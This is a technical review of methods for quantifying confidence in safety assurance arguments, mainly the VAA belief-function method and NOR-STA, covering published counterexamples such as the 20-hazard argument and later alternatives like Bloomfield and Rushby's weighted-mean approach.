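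An auditor rated how well the evidence supported each fact, and the software used belief functions to compute the ratings of the claims. One fact, that the alarm management system handles alarms reliably, rested only on a section of a design report. The auditor considered this weak support, so the software coloured the fact and the claims that depended on it red. The team then ran extra tests of the alarms and added the test plans and results to the argument. After a new assessment, the fact and those claims turned green.

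This use of the method does not depend much on exact constants, because the team could see where more testing would help without a precise verdict on the whole system. However, Górski and colleagues present the case as a demonstration and do not compare the software's findings with those of a reviewer who simply read the argument. They also report the result in colours and not in the words of the two scales, so a reader cannot tell whether the auditor had found signs that the alarms might fail or had merely found too little evidence, a distinction that belief functions are meant to preserve.

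### NOR-STA and its users

The group's later tool, NOR-STA, is a web-based service. By 2012, more than 30 institutions had signed contracts to use it. Górski and colleagues report that users were then applying it to argue for conformity with standards, including standards for healthcare, outsourcing security and self-assessment by public institutions.

NOR-STA does not require users to adopt VAA. In some applications the group used a scale with only three values: accept, partially accept and reject. This scale is quicker to learn and may be enough for an auditor checking a standard one requirement at a time. But it has no separate value for ignorance, so "partially accept" could mean that the requirement is only partly met or that the evidence is incomplete.

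Argevide, a spin-off of Gdańsk University of Technology, has sold NOR-STA since 2014. Górski reported in December 2019 that NOR-STA offered about nine assessment mechanisms, because different fields need different ones, and that developers could easily add more. He gave the mechanism based on belief functions as an example of an advanced one. It kept the two scales, with slightly shorter names for the confidence levels and "uncertain" in place of "lack of confidence". Customers came from sectors including medical, oil and gas, automotive and flight control, and some had reported arguments of up to 8,000 nodes.

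These figures describe the use of NOR-STA, and it is unclear how much of that use involves VAA. Neither the 2012 paper nor Górski's article reports how often customers choose belief functions over the three-value scale or the other mechanisms. NOR-STA's commercial success is therefore weak evidence for the method, though it does show that organisations will pay for software to write, share and assess large arguments.

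Several features of NOR-STA help manage the expert judgements that any such assessment depends on. It records which user made each change to an argument or its assessment, and it can save a named version, such as the one an outside auditor assessed for a certificate. It can also link separate arguments. In Górski's example, the claim that a company's testers are competent has its own argument, and NOR-STA automatically passes the assessment of that claim to every assurance case linked to it.

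Such reuse saves work, but it relies on one assessment suiting every setting. A tester, for example, may be competent to test one kind of software but not another. Górski acknowledges that the right assessment of a component's case can depend on the system around the component, and he names better support for matching these contexts as a future challenge. Another challenge is to update an assessment continuously as the evidence changes, so that certification need not wait for a scheduled audit.

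### Reproducing the results at NASA

The fitted constants are in the NOR-STA software but not in the papers that the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined. The 2011 article graphs the C-rule's function for confidence, but the axis is marked with the letters c1 to c4 instead of numbers, and there is no graph for the verdicts. Graydon and Holloway could therefore reproduce the PIPS example only in NOR-STA, to which Górski's group gave them access.

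Cyra and Górski also write that the group derived four scaling functions from the experiment, although it covered only three rules. They do not explain which constants the SC-rule uses. The most likely ones are the NSC-rule's, given the reason for leaving the SC-rule out of the experiment.

The replication confirms that the group's software produces the answer the group published. The same program supplied both the constants and the result, so the replication is not an independent check of the calculation. NOR-STA also displayed its results without the numbers behind them, so Graydon and Holloway had to compare two slightly different versions of an argument to find how large a change in the ratings would move a conclusion from one confidence level to the next.

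The published example shows that the fitted confidence levels for the C-rule cannot be evenly spaced. If they were, the premises of C0 would have a weighted mean confidence of 0.78. The warrant is "with high confidence tolerable", so even if "tolerable" counted as much as "acceptable", the conclusion's confidence would be only 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.468, which is nearest to "with low confidence". The published answer is "with high confidence". A programmer who implements VAA from the articles alone has to invent constants or keep the even spacing.

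## Counterexamples and later reception, 2013 to 2026

VAA was one of several attempts to use belief functions to calculate confidence in an assurance argument. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) proposed the most similar method in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*. They cite Cyra and Górski for the view that people handle complex inference from uncertain sources badly. Graydon and Holloway found that Cyra and Górski present this view as a result of experimental psychology but cite a computer scientist's paper for it.

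### Methods with similar rules

Ayoub and colleagues have the assessor rate how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is, and the remainder is uncertainty. They ask for both ratings to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For "disjoint" arguments, whose premises complement one another, they use a weighted mean like VAA's C-rule, but without the factor for the warrant.

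For "alternative" arguments, which correspond to VAA's A-arguments, they use Dempster's original rule, while Cyra and Górski use Yager's. In their example, a fault tree analysis (0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient) and test results (0.5 and 0.2) both support the claim that a hazard is rare. Dempster's rule gives sufficiency 0.815, insufficiency 0.111 and uncertainty 0.074. VAA's A-rule gives 0.66, 0.09 and 0.25 for the same ratings. The results differ because the two items contradict each other on a share of 0.19.

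A French group, Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche, took a different approach in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), using belief theory to define confidence and Bayesian networks to propagate it through the argument. They left out disbelief, so a claim had only belief and uncertainty. The group later restored it. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a page from LAAS, the laboratory where Guiochet works, describes a model with belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

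In *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* (2016), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues sorted arguments into three types by their effect on confidence. Their *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (2017) uses experts' decisions on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in those decisions, as VAA does. A further version, *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), allows at most two premises per argument. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (2021), Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina see this limit as a way to combine fewer beliefs at once, and doubt that real safety cases can keep to it. The limit would not help with a rule that multiplies, like VAA's NSC-rule, because a chain of two-premise steps gives the same product as one step with all the premises.

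In *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* (2021), Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet improved the questions put to experts. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, they write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, assign uncertainty to each expression, and derive the combination formula from these. This gives the combination rules a clearer basis than a choice among four ready-made types, but requires more input. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber count four required numbers for each element at the bottom of the tree and three more for each claim above.

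Diemert and colleagues mention a real assurance case with about 500 nodes. If 400 of these were at the bottom, the assessor would have to supply 1,900 numbers. VAA would need 1,000 words, two for each of the 400 elements and two for each of 100 warrants, plus the types and weights. Idmessaoud and colleagues have also tried possibilistic logic, a formalism built on fuzzy sets, because multiplying fractions in their earlier approach distorted confidence as it passed up the tree. Graydon and Holloway had raised a similar problem with VAA.

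### The 20-hazard argument

Graydon and Holloway tested VAA on a typical safety argument. The top claim, C0, is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Its two premises are that all significant hazards have been identified (C1) and that all identified hazards are adequately mitigated (C2). They classified this step as an SC-argument. An NSC-argument with 20 premises, one for each hazard, supports C2.

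They then rated five variants in NOR-STA. In every variant, both warrants are "for sure acceptable" and C1 is "with very high confidence acceptable". Only the ratings of the 20 hazard claims differ. Where the table omits the verdict, it is "acceptable".

| Variant | Ratings of the hazard claims | Result for C2 | Result for C0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 very high confidence, 19 for sure | very high confidence | very high confidence |
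| Counterevidence | 1 very high confidence opposable, 19 for sure | very high confidence opposable | lack of confidence |
| Unsupported | 1 very low confidence, 19 for sure | very low confidence | very low confidence |
| Imperfect A | 4 for sure, 13 very high, 3 high confidence | low confidence | very low confidence |
| Imperfect B | 4 for sure, 1 very high, 15 high confidence | very low confidence | lack of confidence |

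Graydon and Holloway regard the Optimistic variant as unrealistic because safety evidence rarely makes anyone certain that a hazard is under control. The two Imperfect variants are closer to what an assessor would see in practice, and they lead to two complaints.

The counterexamples show two problems with VAA. First, it turns small doubts into a large one. In Imperfect A, the assessor has at least high confidence that each hazard is under control, yet VAA yields very low confidence that the system is safe. Second, VAA gives similar scores to systems that deserve different treatment. Imperfect A has the same result as Unsupported, in which one hazard has almost no evidence of control. Imperfect B has the same result as Counterevidence, in which the evidence indicates that a hazard is not under control. Any threshold that rejected Unsupported and Counterevidence would therefore also reject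 the realistic cases, Imperfect A and Imperfect B.

### Why the doubts multiply

The calculations in this part and the next use ordinary probability or apply the published formulas to evenly spaced values. They do not come from Graydon and Holloway.

If each of 20 hazards has a 95% chance of being adequately mitigated, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 0.36. Large doubt about C2 is then correct, however comfortable the assessor feels about each hazard separately. To be 95% sure of C2, the assessor would need to be about 99.7% sure that each hazard is adequately mitigated.

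The weak point of this defence is its assumption that the doubts are independent. If the same verification tool supplied the evidence for all 20 hazards, the doubts would largely concern that tool, and the probability of C2 could be as high as 0.95. With no information about how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The NSC-rule always multiplies and gives an assessor no way to enter a shared source of doubt.

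The word scale worsens the problem. With even spacing, "with very high confidence" is 0.8 and the next step up is certainty, so the scale has no word for 99.7%. Belief in C2 under Imperfect A would be 0.8¹³ × 0.6³, or 0.012, which rounds to "lack of confidence". NOR-STA gives "with low confidence", two levels higher, so its fitted scaling lowers confidence considerably less than even spacing does, but it still puts a realistic argument near the bottom of the scale.

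The first complaint is therefore right about the usefulness of the output, but multiplication is not itself an error. An assessor with a long list of hazards needs finer distinctions near certainty than VAA's verbal ratings provide.

### Counterevidence and the type of the top step

Graydon and Holloway usually altered the proposers' own examples, so that nobody could dismiss a counterexample by saying they had applied the wrong rule. For VAA they wrote a new argument, because their expertise is in safety, not security. They therefore chose the types themselves, and that choice strongly affects the Counterevidence result.

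C2 is "with very high confidence opposable", but the SC-rule transfers none of that opposition to C0. With even spacing, the result would be stranger than NOR-STA's. C0 would have belief 0.21 and no disbelief, which corresponds to "with very low confidence acceptable", although the evidence is that a hazard is uncontrolled.

If the top step were an NSC-argument, C0 would have belief 0.21 and disbelief 0.53, and the verdict would be "with very high confidence opposable". This result would be distinguishable from Imperfect B's at any threshold.

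Neither type fits the step perfectly. A system with a known hazard that is not adequately mitigated is hardly "acceptably safe", so the failure of C2 should count against C0. The failure of C1 need not, because a hazard missing from the list might still be under control. VAA gives each step one type, but the developer could move C1 below the warrant to support the inference from mitigated hazards to a safe system. With C2 as the only premise of an NSC-argument and a belief of 0.8 in the warrant, C0 would be "with high confidence opposable".

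Retyping does not separate Unsupported from Imperfect A. Neither variant contains any disbelief, so the NSC-rule and the SC-rule give the same result for both. A manager who sees only the overall result would miss the difference between the variants, which appears in the ratings of the individual hazards. One variant needs evidence about a single hazard, and the other needs somewhat better evidence about many.

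### How analysts divide the hazards

The number of hazards is partly a matter of choice, because analysts can split one dangerous state into two or merge two into one. Graydon and Holloway list VAA among three methods whose results depend on this choice, though their worked example uses Ayoub and colleagues' method. In that example, the system has 21 hazards, the evidence about one of them is faulty, and the weighted mean gives the top claim a sufficiency of 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then merge 19 hazards into one, which leaves three, and report a sufficiency of 0.079 and an uncertainty of 0.868. The argument appears to change from acceptable to unacceptable although the system has not changed.

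These last figures seem to contain an arithmetic error. The three remaining ratings for sufficiency are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, with a mean of 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21 instead of 3 gives the printed 0.079. The correct uncertainty is 0.075, so the argument would still pass Graydon and Holloway's rough test, which compares uncertainty with sufficiency. The fall from 0.765 to 0.555 still supports their point, but much less strongly.

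In VAA, the NSC-rule has the opposite effect, since each extra hazard can only lower belief. If analysts split a hazard rated 0.8 into two and rate each part 0.8, the combined belief falls to 0.64. To keep it at 0.8, they would have to rate each part about 0.89, but the closest rating on the verbal scale is "with very high confidence", which is 0.8.

The C-rule would avoid this fall, but with equal weights it would rate C2 "for sure acceptable" in the Counterevidence variant, because the 19 good ratings among the 20 claims would outweigh the bad one. The designer of such a method must choose between a product, which magnifies doubts spread over many claims, and a mean, which can hide a serious doubt about one claim.

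Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques need further validation, without concluding that the underlying theories are wrong. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, and whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores. With enough historical records, researchers could also check whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

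### Criticism since 2021

Later papers mostly cite VAA as an example of the Dempster–Shafer approach and then propose something else. Nešić and colleagues object that none of the earlier methods defines what it means for a claim to be true or for a conclusion to follow from its premises. Two experts may rate a hazard differently because they disagree about the evidence, or because they mean different things by "adequately mitigated". Experts follow VAA's rating steps to choose a verdict and a confidence level, but whoever wrote the claim decides what it means. A reviewer who used no numbers would face the same problem, but in VAA a program also combines the incompatible answers.

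They also blame the rules of Dempster–Shafer theory for unrealistic results when many beliefs are combined. That does not explain Imperfect A, where there is no disbelief and the NSC-rule reduces to the ordinary product for independent claims. Their method calculates a lower limit for the probability of the conclusion by counting only the case in which all the premises hold. They report that it gives the expected values on Graydon and Holloway's cases. For independent premises, however, this limit is also a product, so it falls as the list of hazards grows.

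Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, repeat the objection that the meaning of the numbers is unclear. They add that readers cannot tell from a number how strong the knowledge behind it was. VAA's confidence scale partly addresses this second point, since it records how much evidence is missing, but not whether the source was trustworthy or the method sound.

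Their alternative has only three values: true, false and uncertain. A claim at the bottom of the tree counts as true or false only if the knowledge about it is strong, or if the assessor can justify treating it as an assumption. If the justification for a step is not true, the conclusion is uncertain whatever the values of its premises. VAA treats a warrant with no belief in much the same way.

Hafver and colleagues apply this logic to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool found cracks about as often as experts did in the same images. But nobody had ruled out that experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection came out as uncertain.

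They also give a probabilistic version of their rule. If a is the probability that the supporting argument holds and b is the probability that its justification holds, the conclusion has probability ab + (1 − b)/2. VAA gives the same result for a single premise with no uncertainty of its own, if the uncertainty left by the warrant is then split equally between the conclusion and its negation. Hafver and colleagues advise against using the formula because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

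Practitioners have similar reservations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 of them about quantitative methods in general. Thirteen had a negative opinion and only one a positive one. Two had used such a method on a real system. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Some of their objections are weaker against VAA, whose inputs and outputs are words. An engineer who uses it does not have to defend a figure of 86% to a regulator. But ten interviewees found quantitative results hard to interpret, for example when deciding whether a score was high enough to put a system into service. VAA has the same problem, because Cyra and Górski set no level that a top claim must reach.

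### Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) designed the method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* with Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby had once multiplied confidences themselves, but abandoned this as a general method because the values shrank at every level of the tree and hardly reflected the argument's shape. In a revised version (2026), they still maintain that the new method is not susceptible to the counterexamples.

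Bloomfield and Rushby's main safeguard is to have reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for "defeaters", which are doubts or evidence that could overturn it. Reviewers assign probabilities only after they have resolved these or accepted them as negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster–Shafer methods go wrong by trying to judge soundness, counterevidence and strength in one calculation.

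The calculation itself depends on how the premises, which they call subclaims, support the claim:

- For independent lines of support, they multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis of the code gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.1, so confidence is 99.5%.
- For subclaims that cover separate parts of the problem, they take a weighted mean.
- For subclaims that build on one another in sequence, they multiply the confidences, each conditional on the ones before it.

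They then multiply the result by confidence in a "sideclaim", which states the conditions the step needs and serves much of the purpose of a VAA warrant.

Much of this arithmetic is already in VAA. When neither of two arguments contains disbelief, the A-rule gives the same result as multiplying the doubts. The weighted mean times the sideclaim is the C-rule's formula for belief. The important differences are the earlier review and the treatment of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby regard hazards as separate parts of the problem and therefore average them.

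The next table shows the effect on the 20-hazard argument, with the evenly spaced confidence values treated as probabilities, the hazards weighted equally, and C1 as the sideclaim. Neither pair of authors published these figures.

| Variant | C0 by VAA's product | C0 by the weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Unsupported | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Imperfect A | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Imperfect B | less than 0.001 | 0.55 |

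The mean removes the collapse in the Imperfect variants, but it also ranks Unsupported, which has almost no evidence about one hazard, above both of them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They answer that reviewers would never have judged such a subclaim true, so the argument would have failed before anyone calculated anything. Counterevidence is missing from the table for the same reason. Reviewers therefore protect against these two cases, and they could do the same for VAA if its users had the argument reviewed in this way first.

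Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the division of hazards. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have a mean of 72.5%, but if the first is divided into ten subclaims at 95% each, the mean rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower. That may be true when someone divides one test campaign into ten, but not when each hazard has good evidence of its own. A better answer is to use their weights. If the ten new subclaims share the weight of the old one, the mean stays at 72.5%.

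The weighted mean suits a claim about whether the system will cope with the next hazard that arises. C2 states that every identified hazard is adequately mitigated, so if the hazards are independent, their probabilities of being under control should be multiplied. For 20 independent hazards that each have a 95% chance of being under control, the weighted mean is 95%, but the chance that all of them are under control is 36%.
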